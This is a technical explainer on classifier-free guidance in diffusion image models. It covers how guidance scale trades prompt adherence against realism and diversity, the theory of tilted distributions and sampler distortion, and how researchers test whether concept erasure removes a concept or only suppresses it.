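# Steering generative models away from concepts, and what guidance strength does to fidelity and diversity

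## How a diffusion model is conditioned and how guidance changes it

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image or other sample remains. A text prompt steers the removal. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the sampler usually computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at every step, then adds a multiple of the difference. Users can reverse this arithmetic to push an image away from something they do not want, and developers can write a similar subtraction into the model's weights. These methods raise the questions of whether subtracting a concept removes it from the model or only stops it from appearing, and how much stronger steering reduces realism and variety.

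### From noise to image

Training begins by spoiling images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training image x_0 (a long list of pixel values) and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t counts noise levels from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With their settings, the image's weight, √ᾱ_t, ends below 0.01, so x_1000 is practically pure noise. The formula can produce an image at any noise level in one step, which keeps the computation needed for training low. The training program picks an image and a noise level, draws random noise, and mixes it into the image at that level. A neural network ε(x_t) then estimates the added noise and is trained to minimize the squared error of its estimate.

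The network cannot recover the noise exactly, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. Under squared error the best possible estimate is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each is. That average turns out to carry information about where real images lie. Up to a factor, it is the negative of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy sample:

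ε(x_t) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t)

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a guide for nudging samples toward more likely regions. Subtracting the predicted noise nudges a sample in this way.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler draws x_1000 as pure noise and then repeats one step:

x_(t−1) = [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t)] / √α_t + σ_t · z

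α_t is the fraction of the signal's variance that a single noising step keeps, and ᾱ_t is the product of these fractions up to level t. The last term is a small amount of fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t. Each step subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise, rescales, adds the fresh noise and passes the result back to the network. Because the image is produced over many such steps, altering the prediction at each one can change the final image. Some models predict the clean image or a "velocity" instead of the noise. The same account covers them because, as *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, simple transformations convert between these quantities for a fixed noise schedule.

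### Two predictions from one network

A prompt or class label c enters as an additional input, which gives the conditional prediction ε(x_t, c). Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got an unconditional prediction from the same network by randomly replacing the label with an empty token during training, with a fixed probability. Squared error then trains the network toward the average over images of every kind when the label is missing, and toward the average for the given label when it is present. The experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, but the method is the same for text. Dropping the label 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 percent was consistently worse, so the unconditional task seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity.

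Classifier-free guidance (CFG) combines the two predictions:

ε_guided = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

The multiplier w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, w = 1 gives plain conditional sampling, and values above 1 go past the conditional prediction. Notation differs between papers, which can easily cause errors. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) uses the formula above. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their w is the extra weight s = w − 1 in the notation used here. Their unguided setting of 0 is w = 1 here, and their strongest setting of 4 is w = 5.

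In a made-up example of one guided step, an image has three pixels with current noisy values (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). The network predicts the noise (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) with it. The example uses α_t = 0.64 and ᾱ_t = 0.19, a much coarser step than any in Ho and colleagues' schedule, and omits the fresh noise. The denoising formula then simplifies to 1.25 · x_t − 0.5 · ε.

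| w | Guided noise prediction | Next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) |

The noise value for the third pixel is the same at every scale because the two predictions agree there, and guidance changes only the pixels where the prompt affects the output. In the other two pixels, w = 3 extrapolates to noise values outside the range between the two network outputs, and the next step starts from the shifted sample. Guidance requires two runs of the network per step instead of one.

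CFG grew out of an earlier method that needed a classifier. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained an image classifier on noisy images and added the gradient of its log-probability for the wanted class, multiplied by a scale, to the diffusion model's score. With an unconditional model and a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 percent for the wanted class, but they did not look like that class. Raising the scale fixed this.

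Bayes' rule connects classifier guidance to classifier-free guidance (CFG). Since p(c | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | c) / p(x_t), the gradient of the classifier's log-probability equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score. CFG can compute this difference from the model's two noise predictions, so it doesn't need a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans caution that the identity holds for exact scores, while the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no classifier whose gradient CFG follows.

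### Measuring adherence, fidelity and diversity

Three properties of the output matter here. Adherence is how well samples match the prompt, fidelity is how realistic each sample is, and diversity is how much the samples for one prompt differ. Researchers mostly measure these properties using other neural networks, and each measure is incomplete.

The Inception Score uses an image classifier and is high when each image clearly belongs to some class and the images together spread over all the classes. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that it does not measure variety within a class, so a model that had memorized a few good pictures per class could still score well. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated and real images by the mean and spread of their features inside the Inception network, and lower is better. It responds to both fidelity and diversity, so a single FID value cannot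 show which of them changed. FID also depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues report 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images for the same model.

FID combines fidelity and diversity into one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy. Dhariwal and Nichol's results for a class-conditional ImageNet model at 256 × 256 pixels show why it is useful to measure the two separately. If the scores were exact, their classifier scales of 1 and 10 on this model would correspond to w = 2 and w = 11.

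| Classifier scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

As guidance gets stronger, FID improves and then gets worse, while the Inception Score keeps improving and recall keeps falling. Of the three settings, the one with the best FID has therefore already lost some coverage of the real images. Ho and Salimans found a similar trade-off between FID and Inception Score with classifier-free guidance (CFG).

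FID and recall, as these papers compute them, pool images from all classes, so they can miss a loss of variety within one prompt. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), works on any set of samples and needs no reference images. To calculate it for n samples, one computes the similarity between every pair, divides the resulting matrix by n, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains the result as an effective number of distinct items, from 1 when all samples are identical to n when they are fully dissimilar. Two pairs of duplicate images, with no similarity between the pairs, score exactly 2. The score doesn't measure quality, so a varied set of poor samples scores well, and its reliability depends on the similarity function.

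Researchers commonly measure adherence with the CLIP score, the similarity between an image and a text in the shared space where the CLIP model places both. The score doesn't measure diversity, so a hundred copies of one fitting image score as well as a hundred different ones. Studies of concept erasure, which edits a model's weights so that it stops producing a concept, also use the CLIP score, but the text is the name of the erased concept and the goal is a low score. They also report classifier accuracy, the share of generated images in which a trained classifier recognizes the concept.

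The classifier and the CLIP score can disagree about which method erases a concept better. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. The methods included gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, and UCE, which rewrites the weights through which the prompt influences the image. Under ordinary prompts, the classifier found the concept in 0.6 percent of images after gradient ascent and 4.4 percent after UCE, so gradient ascent looks more thorough. But the CLIP score was lower after UCE (22.4) than after gradient ascent (24.3), which suggests the opposite. CLIP scores also fall in a narrow range, since even concepts that nobody had tried to erase scored only between 28.8 and 31.2.

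Classifier accuracy can also overstate how much of a concept a model can still generate after erasure. In one test, the erased model had to fill in a masked part of a real picture of the concept. After erasure by gradient ascent, the filled region held little or nothing meaningful, yet the classifier still recognized the concept in 61.7 percent of the pictures, compared with 77.7 percent for the unedited model. The classifier scored the whole picture, and most of the evidence was presumably in the part the model had not generated.

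### Suppression and removal

"Unlearning", "forgetting" and "erasing" are used for different goals. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data's effect on a model from suppressing content in its outputs. Both can be tested for a concept. A concept is suppressed if ordinary prompts no longer produce it, which can be checked by generating images from a batch of prompts that name the concept and counting how many show it. A concept is removed if it is no easier to bring back than in a model that never learned it. Checking this requires training a second model from scratch without the concept and trying to recover the concept from both models in the same way.

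Even a clean model, trained without any examples of the concept, could fail a requirement that it never produce the concept. Bogen and colleagues observe that retraining without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman would not rule out images that resemble him, since generative models generalize from the remaining data. A probe, which tests for an erased concept by some route other than an ordinary prompt, can also introduce some of the concept itself. Textual Inversion, a common probe, searches for an artificial word that makes the model reproduce a few supplied pictures, and its inventors meant it to introduce new subjects. Without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to say how much of a recovered concept was in the model before the probe.

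Work on language models uses the same baseline. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data in question. They note that a lower score on the forgotten material is not always better, because the retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a blanket refusal can push the score toward zero. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes the comparison experimentally, through further training on harmless data that excludes the target. Ideally, a retrained model does not recover the forgotten content this way, but unlearned models tend to.

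For image generators, researchers often have no clean model, meaning one that never learned the concept. Retraining a large model is expensive, and someone has to decide where the concept ends, such as whether photographs of people in Spiderman costumes count. Researchers therefore often probe the edited model alone or compare it with the unedited original. Easy recovery is strong evidence that the concept was not removed, but a failed probe is inconclusive because another might have worked. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further criterion, "erasure persistence", which is whether suppression survives when users later fine-tune a released model for their own purposes. Persistence is closer to removal than a clean result on ordinary prompts is, but testing for it still involves no comparison with a model that never learned the concept.

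The most common evidence that a concept has been erased from a model is also the weakest. Someone prompts the model for a dog, gets a coherent picture with no dog in it, and concludes that the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues suggest this inference is appealing because a diffusion model given a meaningless string of letters also tends to return a coherent picture. The CFG formula shows how the inference can fail. If an edit makes the prediction for "a dog" equal to the prediction for an empty prompt, the difference term is zero and the sampler produces an ordinary unconditional image at every w, even though the network may still be able to finish a half-denoised image of a dog.

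Lu and colleagues tested something close to this by letting the original model run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and then giving the unfinished image to the erased model. After erasure with UCE, the classifier found the concept in 62.1 percent of the results, compared with 4.4 percent under ordinary prompts and 78.0 percent for the unedited model. After gradient ascent the figure was 3.2 percent, so the unfinished image alone does not guarantee recovery. But gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE, so some of its resistance may be a general loss of ability. Image classifiers can also retain concepts they were meant to forget. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for classifiers by amplifying internal features tied to the supposedly forgotten class, and found that most of the methods had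 left the information in place.

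## What distribution a guidance scale aims at and what the sampler produces

At every noise level, CFG follows the score of a distribution with a simple formula. Noise predictions and scores differ only by a factor, which is the same with and without the prompt. If p_t is the distribution of images at noise level t, and s = w − 1 is the extra weight, the guided score is

(1 + s) · ∇ log p_t(x | c) − s · ∇ log p_t(x)

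Adding gradients of logarithms corresponds to multiplying densities, so this is the score of

p_t(x | c)^(1+s) · p_t(x)^(−s) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a tilted distribution, or tilt for short. Because p(x | c) / p(x) is proportional to p(c | x), the probability of the prompt given the image, the tilt is the conditional distribution with each image reweighted by p(c | x)^s. If the prompt is twice as probable for one image as for another, the first gains a factor of 2 over the second at w = 2 and a factor of 8 at w = 4.

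Images produced with guidance do not generally follow the tilt of the clean distributions, meaning the formula at zero noise, although guidance is commonly explained that way. The clean tilt is still the natural standard of comparison, because it gives the best possible trade-off between following the prompt and staying close to ordinary conditional sampling.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose an image has a single pixel x. Without a prompt, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the prompt, the mean is 1 and the variance 0.5. Putting both densities into the formula gives, up to a constant, the log-density

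−(1 + s)(x − 1)² + s · x²/2

This is again a normal distribution, with mean 2(1 + s)/(s + 2) and variance 1/(s + 2).

Two numbers summarize the effect. The alignment gain is how much the average of log [p(x | c) / p(x)] rises above its value in plain conditional sampling, and it measures how much more strongly the samples point to the prompt. The KL divergence of the tilt from the conditional distribution measures how far the tilt departs from that distribution. It is the average, over samples from the tilt, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tilt's density to the conditional density, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Both numbers are in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e in probability.

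| w | Mean | Standard deviation | Alignment gain | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

As w increases, the mean moves past the conditional mean of 1 and approaches 2, where the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) is highest. A value somewhat above 1 is less likely than 1 with the prompt, but the drop in likelihood is proportionally larger without the prompt, so the value is stronger evidence for the prompt. The spread also shrinks, and at w = 8 it is less than half its original size.

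Raising w also brings diminishing returns. Going from w = 1 to w = 2 increases alignment by 0.36 nats and KL divergence from the w = 1 distribution by 0.15 nats, while going from 4 to 8 increases them by 0.10 and 0.45 nats. In this example, the total gain in alignment over w = 1 cannot exceed 0.75 nats, but the divergence grows without limit as the distribution narrows toward a single point.

### The most alignment for a given cost

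Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, proved that no distribution can do better than the tilt on these two measures. Their argument is short. Let T be the logarithm of p(x | c) / p(x), so that the tilt is the conditional distribution multiplied by e^(sT) and divided by Z. Then for any distribution q,

KL(q ‖ conditional) = s · (average of T under q) − log Z + KL(q ‖ tilt)

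The last term is zero when q is the tilt and positive otherwise, so the tilt has the lowest KL divergence from the original model among all distributions with the same average T, and the highest average T at a given divergence. This holds for every way of using the model, including other guidance rules and fine-tuning. If a reward replaces T, the same formula gives the optimal distribution for fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

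Plotting cost against gain for the tilts at all scales gives a curve, the ideal frontier, whose slope at each point is s. A small increase in s raises the gain by an amount proportional to the variance of T, and raises the cost by s times as much. In the Gaussian example, the ratio of extra cost to extra gain between w = 4 and w = 8 is about 4.5, between the endpoint slopes of 3 and 7. The slope is zero at w = 1, so the first small amount of guidance adds almost no cost, and each further nat of alignment adds more cost than the one before.

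Metzer and colleagues call the KL divergence a "perception cost". The name is easy to misread, because the divergence measures any departure from the model's own conditional distribution, including one that viewers would like. If a model's unguided images are often malformed, guidance that avoids the malformed ones also makes the divergence positive.

To estimate the frontier for trained models, the researchers sampled from the tilt at a series of noise levels with Langevin dynamics, a method that repeatedly takes a small step along a distribution's score and adds random noise until the samples settle into that distribution. At each level they measured the squared difference between the model's estimates of the clean image with and without the prompt. Summing these squared differences over noise levels gives log Z, and the way log Z changes with s gives the gain and the cost.

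They also checked both quantities against outside references. When used to classify 300 held-out ImageNet photographs from ten classes, T picked the right class up to 91 percent of the time, so it responds to content. To check the cost, they compared guided and unguided images using features from DINOv2, a separate vision network. In all 100 ImageNet classes tested, both the cost and the distance between the two sets of images grew with every increase in the guidance scale. This supports using the cost to measure departure from unguided sampling, but not to measure how good the images look.

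How much must be sacrificed for alignment depends on the condition. In DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that generates ImageNet classes, guidance improved alignment a lot for "goldfish" with little sacrifice, but only a little for "coral reef" even with a large one, so the same guidance scale can be mild for one class and harsh for another. The gain is also measured relative to each model's own unguided images, so it can't be used to rank models by how well they follow a prompt. For "a photo of a zebra", the smaller of two FLUX.2 text-to-image models gained more alignment than the larger one for the same sacrifice. The larger model tended to place its zebras on a plain white background, and the researchers suggest that these images look less like typical photographs of zebras.

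### Coverage lost to guidance

Metzer and colleagues also measure diversity within this framework. They define coverage loss as the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the unconditional one, and a coverage index as e raised to minus that loss. If a prompt picked out a tenth of all images and kept their relative frequencies, the index would be 0.1. In the Gaussian example, the index is 0.55 for plain conditional sampling, 0.19 at w = 4 and 0.11 at w = 8.

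Guidance removes coverage beyond what the prompt already excludes, and the amount equals the alignment gain plus the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the conditional one. This follows because the ratio of the guided density to the unconditional density is the product of the guided-to-conditional and conditional-to-unconditional ratios. Averaging the logarithms over the guided distribution gives the KL divergence plus the average of T, and subtracting the value at w = 1 leaves the KL divergence plus the alignment gain. Stronger alignment therefore always reduces coverage, even when the KL divergence is close to zero.

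Comparing prompts tests the index before any guidance is applied, because a prompt that matches fewer pictures should have a larger coverage loss. The researchers counted how many photographs in COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, matched each of 41 prompts, and compared the negative logarithm of each prompt's share with its loss computed from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fitted line had a slope of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The computed losses were higher by a common offset of about 2.6 nats, which is plausible because the model learned from a much broader collection than COCO.

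The link to visible variety is looser. Across 100 ImageNet classes, the coverage index before guidance had a rank correlation with the Vendi score of 0.60 for real images and 0.63 for the model's unguided samples. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the classes in the same order.) Classes that lost more coverage under guidance also tended to lose more diversity by the Vendi score:

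| Source of samples | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal tilt | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CFG sampler | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The correlations are weaker for the sampler that people use. Agreement was much closer within a class. In 28 of 30 classes, coverage loss and the Vendi score ranked the guidance scales from w = 1 to w = 5 in the same order. This is an easier test, because both measures mostly move in one direction as guidance gets stronger. The sizes of the changes do not match directly, since the Vendi score levels off while coverage keeps falling. Metzer and colleagues attribute the remaining variety to features such as pose and background, which guidance often does not constrain.

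In sample images from FLUX.2 Klein 4B, the loss of diversity varied by prompt. At w = 1, the images for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. Pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at w = 13. But by w = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, every picture of a corgi in space showed it cycling in the same position in front of a galaxy, and only the lighting and the bicycle's design differed. In a larger set of twenty prompts at w = 6.25, landscapes and other scenery lost the least coverage and kept varied compositions. The prompts that lost the most coverage were mostly unusual combinations of objects, and their samples repeated one composition.

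### How far the sampler falls short

These results assume that the sampler produces the tilt. To find out how close CFG comes, Metzer and colleagues needed to measure how far its actual sampling diverges from unguided sampling. The guided and unguided samplers differ only in the guidance term, so the KL divergence between their complete trajectories, from noise to image, is s²/2 times the squared difference between the two denoised estimates, accumulated along the guided trajectories. CFG already computes both estimates, so calculating this divergence takes almost no extra computation.

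The divergence between two samplers' trajectories can overstate the divergence between their images, because different trajectories can lead to similar images. The researchers therefore subtracted an upper bound on this excess, which gave them a lower bound on the divergence between the images. They could then compare that bound with the divergence produced by a tilt with the same alignment gain.

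For the zebra class in DiT-XL/2, the lower bound for the output of CFG at w = 3 was 10.1 nats, compared with 3.9 for the tilt. At w = 5 the bound was 43 nats, compared with 11. Up to w = 3, the bound exceeded the tilt's value by at least 2.7 standard errors in all ten classes tested. At w = 5 the result depended on the class, and the bound was too loose to show a gap for volcano, coral reef and football helmet. FLUX.2 Klein 4B showed a gap for both prompts tested.

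The exact numbers depend on the noise level at which the distributions are compared. These models work on a compressed version of the image whose values have a standard deviation of about 1, and the comparison used distributions that still had noise with a standard deviation of 3. At that level, it covers the overall scene but leaves out most fine detail. The comparison stopped there because at lower noise, small errors in the learned predictions matter more and can't be distinguished from real differences in detail. At a noise level of 2, tested on four classes, the sampler still achieved 25 to 65 percent less alignment than the tilt would at equal cost. The gap therefore seems real for this model, but its size is uncertain, and the bound on the excess cost assumes exact predictions, which no trained model makes.

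### Why the sampler misses the tilt

To produce the clean tilt, a sampler would need the score of the clean tilt with noise added, at each noise level. CFG instead uses the score of the tilt of the two noisy distributions, which differs. In the Gaussian example at w = 4, the clean tilt has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. Adding noise with variance 1 gives mean 1.6 and variance 1.2, whereas adding the noise before tilting gives mean 2.29 and variance 0.86. At this noise level, CFG therefore pulls samples toward a point well beyond the mean of its intended target, and toward a narrower range.

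Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the result also depends on the type of sampler. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, as in the procedure of Ho and colleagues, while DDIM is deterministic after the first random draw. Both produce the same distribution when the scores are exact and there is no guidance, but guidance can make their distributions differ, and neither is guaranteed to produce the tilted distribution.

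Their first counterexample uses two normal distributions with the same mean, one with twice the variance of the other. Rescaled to the variances in the example above, their formulas give an output variance of 1/(w + 1) for the tilt, (1 − 2^(1−2w))/(2w − 1) for DDPM and 2^(−w) for DDIM. Solving the same equations with a conditional mean of 1 also gives the means. Each cell below shows the mean, then the standard deviation.

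| w | Tilt | DDPM with CFG | DDIM with CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33, 0.58 | 1.50, 0.54 | 1.62, 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.60, 0.45 | 1.88, 0.38 | 2.22, 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.78, 0.33 | 1.99, 0.26 | 2.39, 0.06 |

Both samplers overshoot more than the tilt and have less spread. At w = 4, DDPM is close to the frontier, using 1.04 nats for an alignment gain that the tilt would achieve with 0.98. DDIM uses 2.08 nats for a gain that the tilt would achieve with 1.18. At w = 8, DDIM overshoots x = 2, the best value for alignment, by so much that its gain is slightly lower than at w = 4, although it now uses 3.87 nats. Extra guidance can therefore make a sample fit the prompt less well even when the model's scores are perfect.

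The second counterexample has two well-separated clusters, one for each class. Within a cluster, the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) hardly changes, so the tilt is almost identical to the conditional distribution at every w above 1. In simulations with exact scores, both samplers still shifted the output away from the cluster's center, and DDIM also made it lopsided. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers seem to give similar images in practice, and they leave the reason as an open question. In a simulation with three clusters, more overlap between the classes made the samplers' outputs more similar.

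Their main result explains what guided DDPM does instead of sampling from the tilt. When the steps are very small, each guided step is the sum of two familiar steps. The first, the predictor, is a DDIM step that denoises the sample with the plain conditional score. The second, the corrector, is a Langevin step toward a noisy tilt that is stronger than the nominal one, with an extra weight of 2s instead of s. To check this, one can split the guided score into two halves:

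w · cond − (w − 1) · uncond = ½ · cond + ½ · [(2w − 1) · cond − (2w − 2) · uncond]

where "cond" and "uncond" stand for the two scores. The first half belongs to the predictor. The bracket is the score of a tilt whose extra weight is 2w − 2, which equals 2s.

CFG thus alternates between denoising and sharpening. The sharpening targets a stronger tilt than the user asked for, but it takes only one small step at each noise level and never converges. In trials with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, taking several Langevin steps per level strengthened the apparent guidance and tended to improve image quality. With enough steps, some images were good even at w = 1. The equivalence holds only for the stochastic sampler, so it does not explain how the more common deterministic sampler behaves.

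### Samples at the edge of a class

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the deterministic sampler in an even simpler case, where two classes occupy separate intervals on a line, one to the left of zero and one to the right. Every point in the right-hand interval belongs to the right-hand class, so p(c | x) is 1 throughout that class and the tilted distribution is the same at every guidance scale. If the sampler produced this distribution, increasing guidance would not change the distribution of its samples.

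They proved that the samples instead crowd toward the edge of the class farthest from the other class. As s grows, the probability that a sample lies within a constant multiple of 1/√(ln s) of that edge approaches 1 exponentially fast. This bound tightens slowly, by a factor of only about 1.7 when s rises from 10 to 1,000. Output diversity still tends to zero, although the tilt would have preserved all of it.

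The cause lies at intermediate noise levels, where the blurred classes overlap. When a sample is midway between the two classes, their pulls cancel and the unconditional score is close to zero, so the sampler moves toward the wanted class with about 1 + s times the usual force. When the sample is nearer the unwanted class, the unconditional score points toward that class, and subtracting it pushes the sample away even harder. Strong guidance can carry the sample past the far edge of the wanted class. As the noise falls, the sample moves back and stops near that edge.

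A companion theorem covers two overlapping normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, which have unbounded support. For large s, almost all samples guided toward the first class lie beyond √s. The peak of the tilted distribution moves outward far more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of s. At s = 100 it is near 2.5, while √s is 10. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Theoretical insights for diffusion guidance* that, for mixtures of Gaussians, guidance with either DDPM or DDIM raises the confidence that a sample belongs to its class and lowers the entropy of the output.

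The excursion past the edge also makes guidance sensitive to errors in the score, because it takes the sample through regions where noisy training images are rare and the training loss has little weight. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any average error above zero, there are distributions and score estimates for which strong enough guidance leaves nearly all samples outside the range of the data. The guidance strength sufficient to cause this grows only with the square root of log log (1/error), so in the worst case even a far more accurate network allows little additional guidance.

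This is a worst case, and it does not predict when a particular image model will fail. But trained models do produce corrupted images at high guidance scales. Metzer and colleagues found that CFG at w = 7 in DiT-XL/2 turned 98 percent of the pixels white for the ImageNet class "hook". It is unknown whether score errors of this kind were the cause.

### When high dimension removes the distortion

All of these proofs concern one or a few dimensions, while images have many thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that the distortion can disappear as the number of dimensions d grows. They assumed exact scores and studied two Gaussian classes of equal weight. The distance between the classes grows in proportion to √d, while the spread in each direction stays fixed.

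Generation in this setting has two stages. Early on, the noisy sample could still end up in either class. The conditional and unconditional scores differ, and guidance pushes the sample only along the line between the two class centers. Later, the sample is so clearly inside one class that the other contributes almost nothing to the unconditional score, so the two scores are practically equal and the guidance term vanishes, whatever the value of w. Just before this second stage begins, the pull of the class itself has become strong enough to cancel the extra movement caused by guidance, so the finished samples follow the same distribution as they would without it.

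When the number of dimensions d is finite, some of the push remains, and the overshoot relative to the class center is of order 1/√d. In the team's simulations with 5 dimensions, the spread of the samples fell from 1.00 without guidance to 0.85 at w = 2.5 and 0.83 at w = 21. With 200 dimensions, it stayed at 1.00 at all three settings.

The paper describes this as guidance producing the "correct" distribution, meaning the plain conditional distribution. The result shows that guidance has no lasting effect in this limit. It does not show that guidance reaches a tilt different from the conditional distribution, because the two are nearly the same for classes this far apart, as in the second counterexample of Bradley and Nakkiran. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why guidance improves real images, and in their own experiments with image models, guidance reduces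 diversity.

The distortion vanishes in the other setting because the condition selects one of two clusters that move farther apart as the dimension grows, and the sampler settles on a cluster early in sampling. High dimension alone does not remove the distortion. In an image of 1,000 independent pixels, each following the Gaussian example above, the scores for different pixels do not interact, so guidance distorts every pixel exactly as before and the KL divergences add up. At w = 4, the mean of each pixel under guided DDPM is still 1.88.

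Real prompts probably combine both situations. "A zebra" rules out most other scenes early in sampling, but "a misty evening" is a matter of degree, and "a golden retriever" picks out a small part of a larger group of similar images. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, an earlier version of the analysis, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) note that when data has classes and subclasses, there can be several points at which a sample commits to one. In their simulations, having more classes made the difference between the two scores larger and longer-lasting, which gives guidance more time to act.

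Measurements on trained models only partly support the two-stage picture. In several image models, Pavasovic and colleagues observed the difference between the scores rise and then decay during generation, as their theory predicts. But Metzer and colleagues found that the difference, weighted by signal-to-noise ratio, stayed large down to the lowest noise levels. They suspect errors in the learned predictions, since the difference should fade once the class is settled. If they are right, guidance in a real model continues to affect the sample at a stage where it would have almost no effect with exact scores. This is one reason for switching guidance off at some noise levels.

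Imperfect scores may also explain why guidance helps. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network to estimate the scores of a distribution with one dominant cluster and eleven small ones. The network was accurate only near the dominant cluster, so unguided samples in the less likely regions did not match those from exact scores. With w = 3, the samples gathered around the dominant cluster and most of the mismatch disappeared, but guidance neglected the eleven small clusters, which made up about half of the original distribution.

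## How much diversity guidance costs in practice, and which changes reduce the cost

In ImageNet models, FID starts to get worse at quite low guidance scales. Ho and Salimans showed this in 2022 by generating 50,000 pictures at each of many guidance scales, with one model for small images and one for larger ones:

| w | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
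|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best at w = 1.1 for the small images and w = 1.3 for the larger ones, and by w = 2 it is worse than without guidance. The Inception Score is best at w = 5, the strongest setting tested. The paper shows the loss of variety only through sample pictures of a single class, in which individual images became cleaner and more alike as w increased. It also warns that losing variety could do harm where some kinds of image are already underrepresented in the data.

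Text-to-image models show a similar pattern at higher scales. In *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 images from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at each scale. To measure diversity, they made ten images for each of the 1,000 shortest captions and computed the spread of their DINOv2 features. Their formula defines the scale as extra weight, but all their schedules give identical results at a setting of 1, which makes sense only if 1 means no guidance. The table therefore treats their settings as w.

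| w | FID | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 27.2 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 20.5 | 28.0 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 23.8 | 28.2 | 0.99 |

FID first improves at guidance strengths below the range of this table. With a different sampler, the unguided model had an FID of 28.2 and a CLIP score of 22.9. From w = 4 to w = 25, the CLIP score rises by only one point while FID doubles. The recommended setting for this model, 7.5, is well above the one with the best FID, so users accept some loss of realism and variety, as FID measures them, for slightly better prompt adherence and crisper pictures.

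In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, FID fell from 59.2 without guidance to 24.4 at w = 3, then rose to 29.7 at w = 20. Diversity fell from 1.05 at w = 3 to 0.91 at w = 15, then rose to 0.93 at w = 20. The diversity measure counts any difference between images, so the increase at w = 20 may come from images that are corrupted in different ways.

### Why moderate guidance can improve realism

On the perception–alignment frontier, every tilt carries a penalty for moving the output away from the model's own unguided images. FID still improves at first because it compares the output with real images instead. If a tenth of the unguided images are broken and guidance removes exactly those, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, but FID should improve.

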